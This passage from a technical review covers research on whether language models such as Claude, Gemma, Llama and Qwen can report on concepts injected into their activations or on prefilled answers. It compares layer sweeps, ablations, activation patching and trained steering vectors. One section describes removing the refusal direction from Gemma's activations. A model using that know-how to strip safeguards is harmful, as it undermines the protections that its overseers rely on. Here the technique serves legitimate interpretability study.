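*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* later found the same kind of gap in steering, where the best layer for a probe can be far from the best layer for an intervention. An injection sweep is most like the editing half of Hase and colleagues' study, since it finds good places to intervene. The comparison is limited because they changed weights rather than activations and did not compare different kinds of task. Still, their results are a good reason not to infer a mechanism's location from the best layer for an intervention.

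### Three claims about separate mechanisms

If a mechanism is the full set of components and connections behind a behaviour, Claude's naming and prefill tasks almost certainly have different mechanisms, because Claude produces a word in one and a verdict about a word in the other. The important question is how much the mechanisms share, and "several mechanisms" can mean at least three things.

**Different routes to the same component.** The same component responds to the concept in both tasks, but different attention heads bring the concept to it, as in the worked example.

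Both tasks could use the same stored information, such as the concept represented in the activations on the sentence, but depend on different components that respond to it. If one component is in an early layer and the other is in a late layer, the tasks would have different best layers for the intervention.

If the tasks use **wholly separate circuits**, they share only the components that the model needs for nearly everything, such as those that process the words of the prompt.

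All three are compatible with the same best layer or with different ones, so a sweep cannot distinguish them. They make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter disables parts of the model:

| Claim | Disable the reader used in one task | Block the route used in one task | Erase the stored concept used in one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different routes to one reader | Both tasks fail | Only that task fails | Depends on whether the routes start from the same store |
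| Different readers of one store | Only that task fails | Only that task fails, unless the readers share the route | Both tasks fail |
| Wholly separate circuits | Only that task fails | Only that task fails | Only that task fails |

These predictions assume that no backup component takes over for the disabled one. The experimenter also has to test the model on an unrelated task, such as copying the sentence. If disabling a component breaks that task too, disabling it may simply have damaged the model's ability to read.

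The table also shows why a double dissociation would not establish which of the three claims is true, even if it came from disabling components. Under all three, an experimenter could find two parts of the model that each affect only one task. To show that the circuits are wholly separate, the experimenter would also have to look for shared parts and find none.

A different test is to add the concept close to the reader, bypassing the route. If both tasks used the same reader and differed only in their routes, this should work in both. Lindsey's control injection comes close to such a test. It added the concept on the user's question, much nearer to the verdict, and did not make Claude similarly willing to accept the word. This counts somewhat against a single reader that responds to the concept wherever it appears, but it is not decisive, because the vector may never have reached the token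 where the model began its verdict.

The circuits Lindsey proposes for the two tasks fit the second claim best. Retrieval heads and concordance heads are different components, but both may read the concept from the model's activations on the sentence. His suggestion that the two tasks may use entirely different mechanisms is closer to the third claim, but his sweeps give no reason to prefer it to the second.

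## Tests on individual components: which parts each self-report uses

Researchers have disabled or replaced parts of a model to test three kinds of self-report: detecting an injected concept, locating an injection, and recognising a prefilled answer.

Two components are *stages* of a task if the model uses both to produce one answer. Nearly every answer takes several steps, so finding two stages is not evidence that self-report has two mechanisms. Two tasks have *separate mechanisms* to the extent that disabling the components used for one leaves the other unaffected, so an experimenter has to measure performance on both tasks.

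Rubin and colleagues trained a probe that located injections better than chance even in a network with random weights, which cannot report anything. Probes therefore cannot replace these tests.

### The detection circuit in Gemma 3 27B

Macar and colleagues looked for the components that let Gemma 3 27B detect a concept injected at layer 37. Attention mattered little. Ablating all the attention heads in a layer hardly changed the detection rate, and none of the 50 heads that seemed most influential helped a probe tell detected concepts from undetected ones. The MLPs mattered more, especially the one in layer 45. That MLP was also the only component whose output clearly raised detection when copied from a run with an injection into a run without one.

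They used transcoders to see what the MLPs compute. A transcoder is a separately trained approximation of an MLP that rebuilds the MLP's output as a sum of many *features*. Each feature has a fixed direction and an activation, a number that measures how strongly the feature is present at a given point in the text. The Gemma transcoders have about 262,000 features per layer, and researchers can often guess what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most.

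An experimenter can then change one feature at a time by adding a correction to the MLP's output:

correction = (target activation − current activation) × feature direction

Suppose a feature's activation is 2,000 without an injection and 500 with one. Adding 1,500 times the feature's direction during the injected run cancels its response to the injection by returning its value to 2,000.

Macar and colleagues first scored each feature by how much it pushes the answer towards "Yes" rather than "No":

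score = [feature direction · (unembedding of "Yes" − unembedding of "No")] × activation

They called the 200 features with the most negative scores *gates*. In ordinary text, the top-ranked gate, which is in layer 45, is most active just before an emphatic "no", as in "oh no" or "can't say no". In the experiment, it is most active when nothing is injected, and its activation falls as the injection gets stronger (a correlation of −0.85). Its activation also falls when the vector points the opposite way, so a graph of activation against strength looks like an upside-down V.

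This shape may explain why reversed concept vectors worked about as well as ordinary ones in Claude Opus 4.1. Gemma can also detect some vectors in both directions. Macar and colleagues injected the difference between two concept vectors, as well as the reverse of that difference. Gemma detected both for 23.3% of pairs of concepts it detects well, compared with 3.2% of pairs it detects poorly.

A single feature cannot produce the upside-down V, so the gate must receive a signal from earlier in the model that the activations are unusual. Macar and colleagues found features, which they call *evidence carriers*, that become steadily more active as the injection gets stronger and that lower the gate's activation. Some are specific to a subject, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to many concepts. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and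 they are most common in layer 38, directly after the injection. The gates are in layers 45 to 61.

The circuit works as follows:

1. Without an injection, the gates are active and push the answer towards "No".
2. An injection at layer 37 activates evidence carriers, mostly in the next few layers.
3. The evidence carriers lower the activation of the gates.
4. With less of a push towards "No", the model can report an injected thought.

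The third step has direct support. For six concepts, Macar and colleagues removed the contribution of all the evidence carriers at strength 4, and the top gate's activation roughly doubled, from 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Removing features with only weak connections to the gate had little effect. Two other gates showed the same pattern.

They also reset each group of features to its uninjected values and measured both detection and prefilled identification.

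| Features reset | Detection rate | Prefilled identification rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gates (up to 200) | 39.5% → 10.1% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
| Evidence carriers (441,000) | 38.6% → 13.8% | 57.7% → 38.3% |

Resetting the gates removes about three quarters of the detections but only a fifth of the correct names, so the model can still name many concepts through other components. Losing the evidence carriers removes about two thirds of the detections and one third of the correct names. This pattern best fits two tasks that draw on some of the same information but use different components to read it. Many correct names probably survive the loss of the carriers because the injected vector is still in the residual stream while the model writes.

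Part of the difference between the tasks comes from how Macar and colleagues chose the gates. They picked features that favour "No" over "Yes", and such features should matter more for a yes-or-no question than for naming a concept. They did not run the reverse test, which would be to find the features that most favour the concept's name, reset those, and measure detection. Their results therefore give only half of a double dissociation, and that half is partial because resetting the gates also made naming somewhat worse.

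The gates may not be specific to introspection either. In ordinary text, they respond before "no" in interviews and in idioms like "look no further". An injection that lowers them could make Gemma more likely to say yes to unrelated questions too, the kind of bias that explained all the yes-or-no results in Llama 3.1 8B. Resetting the 200 features that most favour "Yes" made no real difference, so the injection does not seem to work by adding a push towards "Yes". But it could still bias Gemma's answers to unrelated questions by removing a push towards "No". Measuring the gates during unrelated yes-or-no questions would settle this.

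The gates are also only part of the circuit. When Macar and colleagues copied the gates' activations from injected runs into runs without an injection, the model reported a thought on at most 25.1% of trials. The figure was about 10.5% for the evidence carriers.

### Moving the injection without moving the decisive component

In Gemma, the MLP in layer 45 mattered most for detection whether Macar and colleagues injected the vector at layer 29 or at layer 37. Of the Gemma results, this one bears most directly on layer sweeps. The two injection layers are eight layers apart, or 13% of the model's depth, which is close to the gap between Claude's two best layers. The concept vectors also differed, because the extraction layer changed with the injection layer.

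This experiment shows that injections at layers 29 and 37 in Gemma can both act through the same MLP in layer 45. So if two self-report tasks had their best layers at 29 and 37, we couldn't safely conclude from that alone that they use different components.

The injection layer can affect which components respond. Macar and colleagues compared only two injection layers, both before layer 45. A vector added at layer 50 cannot change the output of layer 45, so any detection would have to depend on later gates. The MLP in layer 45 is also only part of the mechanism, since the model still detected many injections without it. Both experiments used the detection task, so they show that one component can respond to injections at different layers, but not that two different tasks share it.

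### Gate heads and router heads

In a localisation test, attention has to carry the effects of the injection to the end of the prompt. Zou and colleagues looked for the attention heads that do this in Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model had to name one of ten positions or answer "none".

They first compared activations at the last token of the prompt. In the middle layers, activations began to differ between trials where the model would report a position and trials where it would answer "none". The ten injection positions became easy to tell apart somewhat later, quite suddenly from one layer to the next. This suggested looking in the middle layers for heads that affect *whether* the model reports a position, and in the later layer for heads that affect *which* position it reports.

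For the first group, Zou and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to select 32 attention heads in each model, about 3% to 4% of its total. They call these *gate heads*, which differ from the gates in Gemma 3 27B because those are MLP features. They tested the gate heads by copying the heads' outputs at the last token between runs with and without an injection.

| Model | "None" answers in injected runs, before and after resetting gate heads | Position reports in runs without an injection, before and after copying in gate heads from an injected run |
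|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 37.7% → 81.5% | 10.6% → 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% → 60.7% | 37.2% → 69.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% → 80.7% | 12.2% → 62.6% |

The effects are large in both directions, and larger than those of random sets of 32 heads from the same layers. But the procedure chose heads separately for each direction, and a model's two sets share only 16 to 18 heads, so "the gate heads" are not a single fixed group.

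To find the second group, Zou and colleagues reset one head at a time and measured how often the model still named the right position. Resetting most heads made almost no difference. The exceptions were one or two heads, which they call *router heads*, in the layer where the positions become easy to tell apart. After an injection, these heads pay more attention to the token right after the altered one. When Zou and colleagues forced them to attend to the token after a different candidate, Qwen named that candidate on 63.2% of trials and Llama on 70.0%. The effect was weaker in Gemma, which named the other candidate on 36.0% of trials and the altered one on 27.6%.

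They then give the two groups of heads conflicting positions. Suppose one run has an injection at position 3 and another at position 7. They copy the gate heads' outputs from the first run and the router heads' outputs from the second into a third run with no injection. If the model answers 7, the position came from the router heads.

| Model | Reports the router heads' position | Reports the gate heads' position | Reports any given other position |
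|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 38.0% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.1% | 4.9% | 2.0% |

The model's answers matched the router heads' position far more often than the gate heads' position. In Llama, the gate heads' position was even less common as an answer than the average position that neither group came from. Many of the remaining answers were "none", which made up about half of all answers in Qwen.

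The router heads also have little effect without the gate heads. Copying only the router heads' outputs into a run without an injection raised position reports from 10.6% to 14.1% in Qwen and from 37.2% to 42.7% in Llama, and slightly lowered them in Gemma. But resetting only the router heads in an injected run raised the share of "none" answers by 6 to 14 percentage points, so they have some influence on whether the model reports anything. Zou and colleagues therefore describe the roles of the gate and router heads as main contributions, not as completely separate functions.

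As with the Gemma features, the selection method made this result more likely. The procedure selected gate heads for changing how likely the model was to report any position, whether or not the position was correct. When it selected heads for producing reports, it also fixed the router heads' attention on the correct token, so the gate heads did not have to supply a position. The experiments still show that such a division is possible and works on new concepts and prompts, but a different search might have found heads with mixed roles.

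They also examined why the gate heads respond more strongly to concepts that a model locates well than to concepts it locates poorly. An injection changes the keys that a head uses to assign attention, and the effect depends on how large this change is and how well it lines up with the head's query. The main component of the change was only 1.08 to 1.22 times larger for the well-located concepts, but the query was 1.20 to 1.80 times more sensitive to it. So a longer vector is not necessarily easier to report. If the same is true of vectors from different layers, a score in a layer sweep could fall because the same heads are less sensitive to the new vector.

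We don't know whether the same gate and router heads would handle an injection at layer 10, because Zou and colleagues used only one injection layer per model, always a very early one. In OLMo 3 32B, localisation gets much worse when the injection moves from layer 0 to layer 6. An experiment with router heads could show whether the heads stop finding the altered sentence or whether something fails after them.

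It is also unclear how the gate heads relate to the gates in Gemma 3 27B. Macar and colleagues found no attention head that detection depended on, while Zou and colleagues changed many answers by altering 32 heads. The tasks may explain this difference, because in the usual detection task the vector is already present at the token where the model starts its answer, so no head has to bring it there. But the models and methods also differ. Macar and colleagues examined individual heads and whole layers rather than selected groups across several layers, and Zou and colleagues did not study the MLPs. Nobody seems to have tested whether either set of gates has a role in the other task.

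### Replacing the stored record of the user's question

In Claude, the best layer for the prefill task was nearer the middle than for the other tasks. G. and Lindsey (2026) came closest to a component test of this task in *From Simulation to Enaction*, using Llama 3.1 70B. They told the model there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the beginning of its response. The model had to answer a question, review its answer, and end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

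The prompts came in eight pairs. Each pair had an open prompt, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and a specific one, such as a request to describe haggis. Both prompts had the same number of tokens, so G. and Lindsey could swap what the model had stored about them.

While a model generates text, the program stores each attention head's keys and values for earlier tokens. The values are what the head copies from those tokens. G. and Lindsey replaced the keys and values at the user's tokens with those from the paired prompt. The conversation's text stayed the same, but when later tokens attended to the user's question, the attention heads read keys and values computed from a different question.

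In one version of the experiment, the model wrote its own answer to the open prompt and correctly judged that the answer had not been prefilled. When G. and Lindsey replaced the record of the open prompt with that of the haggis prompt, the model wrongly judged that its answer had been prefilled. They tried starting the replacement at different points, from the first token of the answer to the beginning of the model's self-analysis. For all eight pairs, at least one starting point produced a false verdict, but starting at the first token did so for only five. Trying several starting points gives more chances of producing a false verdict, so five of eight is the more cautious figure.

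The other version tested the opposite effect, whether the patch could make the model accept a real prefill. G. and Lindsey started the answer to the open prompt with text about haggis, which the model normally recognised as a prefill, and replaced the record with that of the haggis prompt. They tested this on the five pairs where the model had reliably noticed short prefills. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 for four pairs and to 0.16 for the fifth. A patch that only confused the model might cause false accusations, but it would be unlikely to remove correct ones so consistently.

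These results support part of Lindsey's guess that attention heads in Claude compare a word in the answer with a stored intention. In Llama, the verdict depends on whether the answer matches information stored at the user's tokens. But G. and Lindsey did not find the heads that make the comparison. They also replaced the information throughout the model, so their experiment does not show at which depth the model uses it. Replacing the keys and values in a few layers at a time could show whether this information comes mainly from the middle layers, where Lindsey's injections worked best.

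A single reader could explain Claude's two best layers if the concept has to move from the sentence to the start of the answer before it reaches the verdict. In Llama, the patch could work even when it began after the model had finished the answer in question. The activations on that answer were then unchanged, so the new information must have gone from the user's tokens to the self-analysis without passing through the answer. If Claude works the same way, the extra step is a less likely reason for its earlier peak.

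It is less clear that the stored information is an *intention*. The model might just check whether the answer fits the question. The haggis prompt mentions haggis, so replacing the record also changes what the user seems to have asked for, and an answer about some other food would then look wrong whatever the model had meant to say. Such a check cannot easily explain why the model noticed the haggis prefill before any patch, since haggis is a good answer to a request to think of a food. But the model may have noticed it because "Haggis is" is an abrupt way to begin that answer, and the system prompt had told the model to look for unnatural openings.

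Lindsey's injections in Claude partly avoid this problem because they add a concept without replacing the whole request, but they don't clearly separate a remembered intention from a judgement of fit either.

G. and Lindsey also compared the verdict with a less explicit form of self-recognition. Chat models are more certain about the next token when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's. Part of this effect depends on an internal representation of how surprising the latest token was, and steering along that representation changes the model's certainty. The model could plausibly use the same signal to recognise a prefill.

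To test this, they split the patch's effect on the output of attention into the part that lies within the representations of surprise and uncertainty they had identified, and the remainder. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the remainder reproduced the patch's full effect on the verdict. So the information that changed the verdict lies outside those representations.

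The explicit verdict and the change in certainty therefore seem to rely on different information, but only one of these behaviours is a self-report. The patch may also have contained very little information about surprise, which would weaken the test. A stricter test would steer the surprise representation directly and check whether the verdict changes.

### Stages of one task, or mechanisms for different tasks

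Most of these experiments found stages in producing a single answer. Evidence carriers and gates contribute to the same yes-or-no answer in Gemma, and gate heads and router heads contribute to the same answer about a position. The model reports few positions unless the gate heads have responded to an injection. The gate and router heads would look like a double dissociation only if "whether" and "where" were treated as two tasks. These heads show how a model locates an injection, but they provide little evidence about how many mechanisms it has for other self-reports.

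Of these tests, only resetting the gates in Gemma 3 27B compares two self-reports, detecting an injected thought and naming it. In the ordinary task, these are two parts of one answer. They become separate tasks only when the experimenter prefills the claim that a thought was detected. Resetting the evidence carriers reduced performance on both tasks, so wholly separate circuits are unlikely.

No study seems to have disabled the components behind one of Lindsey's three tasks and then measured performance on another. One such test would be to reset Gemma's detection gates and check whether the model can still recognise a prefill. Training an extra bias vector improves detection in Gemma and makes the model worse at recognising prefills, but this adds a vector rather than disabling a component the model normally uses.

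Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, ran the right general kind of cross-task test, but they compared making a decision with reporting on it. They trained Qwen3 32B to choose products on behalf of fictional characters, such as a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. Each character had randomly generated preferences over five attributes, such as noise and price. In a separate conversation, the model was asked to state how much weight it gave each attribute, which it had not been trained to do.

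Early in training, the model's choices followed the preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports matched its choices poorly (0.25). Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Atkinson and colleagues used the early and late versions to build 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on one new character. Both models in each pair made good decisions, but only one reported its preferences accurately.

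The training for the new character was stored in an adapter, a set of small added weight matrices. Atkinson and colleagues estimated how much each matrix mattered for one task, switched on only the most important ones, and measured how much of the adapter's effect this recovered on the other task. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than inaccurate ones to recover the same share. The weights that mattered for decisions and those that mattered for reports therefore overlapped much more when the reports were accurate.

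In the accurate reporters, the most important adapter weights for both tasks were in layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate reporters, they were in layer 38 for reports but layer 49 for decisions. This difference is better evidence about components than a difference between best injection layers, because the importance scores estimate how much the weights in each layer contribute. Atkinson and colleagues then checked the overlap by switching weights on and off, a check missing from the argument based on Claude's two best layers.

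The same design could be used on two self-report tasks. An experimenter would find the components that matter most for detecting an injection, disable them, and measure both detection and prefill recognition. They would then repeat the test with the components that matter most for prefill recognition. Only Anthropic can do this with Claude Opus 4.1, because its weights are not public. Gemma 3 27B has public weights and transcoders, and researchers have already identified many of the components needed for the detection half.

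## Evidence that self-report tasks share machinery

Tests on individual components have rarely compared one self-report with another, so several self-reports could still depend on one large shared component. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that they do in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found that several kinds of report depend on the same small part of its activations.

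### Concepts the model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find the concepts a model is ready to mention, even if it is not about to mention them. The logit lens works poorly for this in earlier layers, where a concept's direction differs from its direction at the end of the model. Their *Jacobian lens* corrects for the difference. For each layer L, they measured how a small change in the residual stream at one position changes the final stream at that position and all later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

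J(L) = average of ∂h(final layer, same or later position) / ∂h(layer L, position)

Multiplying the unembedding by this matrix gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. On average, the direction for "bread" raises the score of "bread", now or later in the text, more than any other direction does. Typically, only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. An activation's *J-space component* is the part that a few of these directions can reproduce. These components account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

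Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and it said soccer. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, it said rugby. They also ran a version of the injected-thought task in which they added a concept's direction only on the user's message and began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought. The model named the injected concept on most trials.

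Both results are partly true by construction, since the lens is designed to find directions that make a model say particular words. For a fairer test, Gurnee and colleagues took ordinary concept vectors, computed with Lindsey's method, and split each into its J-space component, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space components put the new item among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials in the naming test, compared with 5% for the remainders. In the injected-thought test, the remainders produced few correct names even at several times the strength. Both kinds of report therefore depend mostly on the same small component.

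The model uses this component for more than reports. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to work out that the animal is a spider, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, swaps like this produced the intended new answer 70% of the time.

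Gurnee and colleagues also looked for attention heads that carry J-space content between token positions. They selected the top 1% of heads in the relevant layers and set their outputs to zero. The rate of correct names in the injected-thought test fell from 0.54 to 0.09, while zeroing the same number of random heads from those layers did not lower it. The model's most likely next word in ordinary text changed at only 5% of positions, so zeroing the selected heads had not simply broken the model.

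This is strong evidence for a common store of concepts, but it is less informative about what happens before and after the store. The injected-thought test used a prefilled claim, so it measured only naming. Another of the experiments gives some reason to think that detection works differently. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the Spanish direction for the French one on the tokens of the question that followed. The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence among the Spanish ones. So a model can still detect an oddity in a text after a change that alters its report about that text.

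Prefills may also affect the store. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to choose between two options, then prefilled the start of an answer that picked the option it had rejected. Right after this prefill, the lens showed the word "BUT" much more strongly than after a prefill with the preferred option. The model still argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases. They did not ask the model whether it had meant to choose that option, or test the effect of removing the "BUT" direction, so the link to Lindsey's prefill task is only suggestive.

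### One store and two best layers

Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, whatever the model's depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives meaningful words from about layer 38 to layer 92. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones mostly show the next word of the text. A test that did not use the lens suggests that the early noise is not just a failure of the lens. When Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names, the activations followed the blend smoothly in early layers, then settled on one country from about layer 38 onwards.

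They did not study Claude Opus 4.1. If its store covers a similar range of layers, both of the model's best layers fall well inside that range, and an injection at either layer could write a concept into the same store.

The experiments also show how a common store can produce different best layers. In the spider example, the model needs "spider" before it can compute "8". Swapping the unspoken step took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer, which is roughly the gap between Claude Opus 4.1's two peaks. Both swaps used J-space directions and affected the same final answer. In another example, the model needed a concept's direction in earlier layers to avoid mentioning the concept, but only in later layers to name it. The best layer may therefore depend on when a task needs the concept.

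This fits the claim that self-reports use different components to read the same store. The store is not specific to self-report, because the model also uses it to count a spider's legs.

### Removing the tendency to refuse

Some changes to a model improve self-report without adding any information about the injection. Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removed the direction that underlies refusals from Gemma 3 27B's activations. For a direction r of length 1, this means subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it:

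h → h − (h · r)r

They suspected that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. With concepts injected at layer 37 and strength 2, the removal had these effects:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 7.3% |
| Detection with the right name | 4.6% | 24.1% |

Four other models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, gave similar results. Training on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer affirmed having thoughts and internal states and the other denied it also raised detection substantially.

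A greater tendency to answer yes could explain nearly all of the gain, even if Gemma became little better at examining its own state. Suppose the model computes one number for how unusual its activations are, and answers yes when that number passes a threshold. Suppose also that the number follows one bell curve with an injection and another without, and that both have the same spread. The rates after the removal then imply that the centres of the curves are about 1.8 standard deviations apart. With the same curves, raising the threshold until only 10.8% of injections pass lowers the false positive rate to about 0.1%, which an experimenter could easily measure as zero.

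The two bell curves simplify the real data, since Gemma detects some concepts almost always and others never. Still, the calculation shows that the removal may not have improved detection itself. The circuit also seems to have stayed much the same. The MLP in layer 45 still mattered most, and its main gate responded to injections as before.

The share of detections that came with the right name hardly changed, from 43% before to 38% after. So some of the additional detections also came with the right name, although the injected vector can push the model towards that name once it has said yes.

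If the same reluctance to make claims about internal states affects many self-reports, it is a shared component. It would act near the end of the computation, after possibly quite different components have detected an injection or recognised a prefill. An experimenter could test how widely it is shared by removing the refusal direction and then measuring localisation with a forced choice between sentences. The model has to pick a sentence in that test, so being more willing to claim an injection should not improve its accuracy.

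### A trained vector that helps detection and naming

Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector to add to Gemma's activations on every prompt. They used 8,000 examples covering 400 concepts, and half of the examples had no injection. The target answer either claimed a detection and named the concept or denied any injection. On 100 new concepts, the best version raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points, detection with correct naming by 54.7 points, and correct naming after a prefilled claim of detection by 21.9 points. There were still no false positives.

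The trained vector, added at layer 29, also helped when the injection came at a later layer. Layer 29 runs before such an injection, so the vector must have changed what later layers did with it. The same vector helped with injections at many depths, which suggests that those injections act through some of the same late components.

The trained vector is weaker evidence that detection and naming share a mechanism. Macar and colleagues trained both abilities together, because every target answer for an injected concept both claimed detection and named the concept. The two abilities also differed in where the vector helped. Adding it almost anywhere in a broad range of layers improved detection, but prefilled naming improved only in a narrower range.

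A lower threshold could again account for much of the gain in detection. If the two bell curves were three standard deviations apart, a threshold that caught 75% of injections would wrongly flag only about 1% of the other trials. A lower threshold could not explain the 21.9-point gain in prefilled naming, where the model no longer has to decide whether to say yes. Macar and colleagues conclude that the vector mainly makes the model report more assertively and does not alter the underlying mechanisms.

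The same vector makes Gemma worse at recognising prefills. This is the most direct evidence on transfer between two of Lindsey's tasks, and it is evidence against the vector improving self-report in general. The tasks could still share a mechanism, because a more assertive model might also be more likely to claim that it meant a word someone else had written.

### Does training on one self-report improve another?

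Detection can also improve without any training on self-report. Macar and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from different stages of its training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to favour the better answer in a pair. They also trained the SFT version further on 5,000 preference pairs.

| Version of OLMo | Detection rate minus false positive rate | Detection with the right name |
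|---|---|---|
| Official SFT version | −11.5 points | 1.7% |
| Official DPO version | +9.8 points | 3.5% |
| SFT version, further SFT on the better answers | −13.5 points | 4.6% |
| SFT version, then DPO on the pairs | +14.4 points | 7.0% |

A negative difference means that the model reported injections more often when there were none than when there was one. DPO fixed this, and preference pairs from any single subject area in the data were enough. The model must therefore detect injections with abilities it can learn from quite different material. This is some evidence for general machinery, although Macar and colleagues measured the effect only on the injected-thought task.

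The table also shows that a model can name an injected concept without being able to detect the injection. The model given further SFT on the better answers reported an injection and named the concept correctly more often than the official DPO version, but it could not tell injected trials from the others at all.

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2026) trained a model to detect steering. According to Macar and colleagues, the model detected steering with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false positives, and it identified 71.2% of concepts absent from its training data. Later layers gradually turned different injected vectors towards one common direction, which suggests a shared detector for many concepts. The training also weakened the model's refusals. This matches the result in Gemma, where weakening refusals improved detection.

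However, new concepts are an easier test than new tasks. These results do not show whether the trained model also got better at recognising prefills or locating an altered sentence.

Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) found that training models on reports about some preferences carried over to reports about others. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call this work the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for fictional people with random preferences, then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, such as price. The models' reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50.

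Further training on accurate reports raised these correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for new people. It also improved reports about preferences the models already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller model. A shared way of reporting preferences would explain this well. But both tests involve the same kind of report, and Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may be recalling stored facts about their preferences instead of observing a decision as they make it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether detecting an injection has anything in common with disowning a prefill.

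### The same models lead on several tasks

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best on all three of Lindsey's injection tasks. This is unlikely to be chance, because if the rankings of his nine production models were random on each task, the same two models would take the top two places in all three only about once in 1,300 times.

A common mechanism for self-report is only one possible reason these two models lead across tasks. More capable models tend to do better on many tasks, including ones with little in common, and these two models are also closely related. Their lead would be stronger evidence of a common mechanism if the ranking of the other seven models also matched across tasks, and if that ranking differed from their ranking on ordinary tests of ability.

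A model can do well on some self-report tests just by understanding the text. In one such test, Llama 3.1 8B sees sentences with labels that researchers computed from its own activations, and then has to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained probes on the input embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them. For labels based on the main direction of variation in the activations, the probes did at least as well as the model. When the labels no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the most common label. Success on this test could therefore correlate with success on concept injection because the model is good at reading, even if the two tasks don't share any access to its activations.

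### One detector for anything unusual

Concept injection does not have this problem, because the text stays the same. Singh and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that in Lindsey's design, "a thought was injected" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model could succeed with a general detector of irregularity. They compare this to a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is too long. The rule would be accurate without representing the model's own state as such.

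They therefore added a third kind of trial, with no injection, in which the prompt began by telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to mention it in every answer. When the models could only choose between an injection and no injection, they often called these trials injections. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 32.9% of these trials, compared with 35.8% of trials with a real injection. For Gemma 3 27B, the rates were 48.5% with the obsessive text and only 10.9% with a real injection.

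The models then got a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows with one version of the question:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the obsessive text | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After an injection, the model named the prompt as the source almost as often as its activations. Singh and colleagues reasonably conclude that it could not reliably tell the two apart. But it reported an injected thought more than twice as often after an injection as after the text, so its answers carried some information about which had occurred. A single measure of how unusual something is could produce this pattern if injections scored higher on it.

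The choice of injection layer may have made the test harder than necessary. The best layers in these experiments were between 2 and 8, so nearly the whole model processes the added vector, much as it would process a change in the text. It is less surprising for a model to confuse the two at these layers than it would be for an injection in the middle of the model. In Gemma, Singh and colleagues used layer 8 for the choice between two answers, whereas Macar and colleagues found that the model detected 39.0% of injections at layer 37. The Gemma comparison is therefore between a strong manipulation of the text and an injection that the model seldom noticed.

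If the objection is right, it strengthens the case for shared machinery, because one detector of irregularities could respond to an injected concept, an altered sentence and a prefilled word that does not belong in the answer. The detector would not be enough on its own, since naming a concept or a position takes further steps. There is also some evidence that it does not explain prefill recognition. In Llama 3.1 70B, the information that changed the verdict on a prefill lay outside the representations of surprise that G. and Lindsey had identified.

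Zou and colleagues reply that anomaly detection can be a form of introspection rather than an alternative to it. Under their definition, which follows Lindsey's criteria, noticing an internal change is introspection if the report depends on the change, does not rely on reading the model's own output, and is not a direct translation of the added vector into an answer. Their models also have to say where the change is, which they could not do from a general sense that something is wrong.

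To test the role of the text, they replaced one of the ten candidate tokens with the concept word, without an injection. The models rarely identified its position, so an unusual word was not enough. This is a milder test than the obsessive text because "bread" barely stands out in a list of unrelated words.

Part of the disagreement is about what introspection means. Singh and colleagues require a representation of another internal state, and they accept that a model could have one without knowing whether a change came from the prompt or from an injection. A model that fails their three-way test may therefore still be introspecting, and passing would not prove that it is. They suggest checking whether a feature that supposedly represents abnormal processing responds to several kinds of abnormality, and whether the model also uses it for other purposes, such as expressing less confidence in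 an answer. A feature that passed both checks would also be a good candidate for a component that several self-reports share.

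## How to run and report a layer sweep

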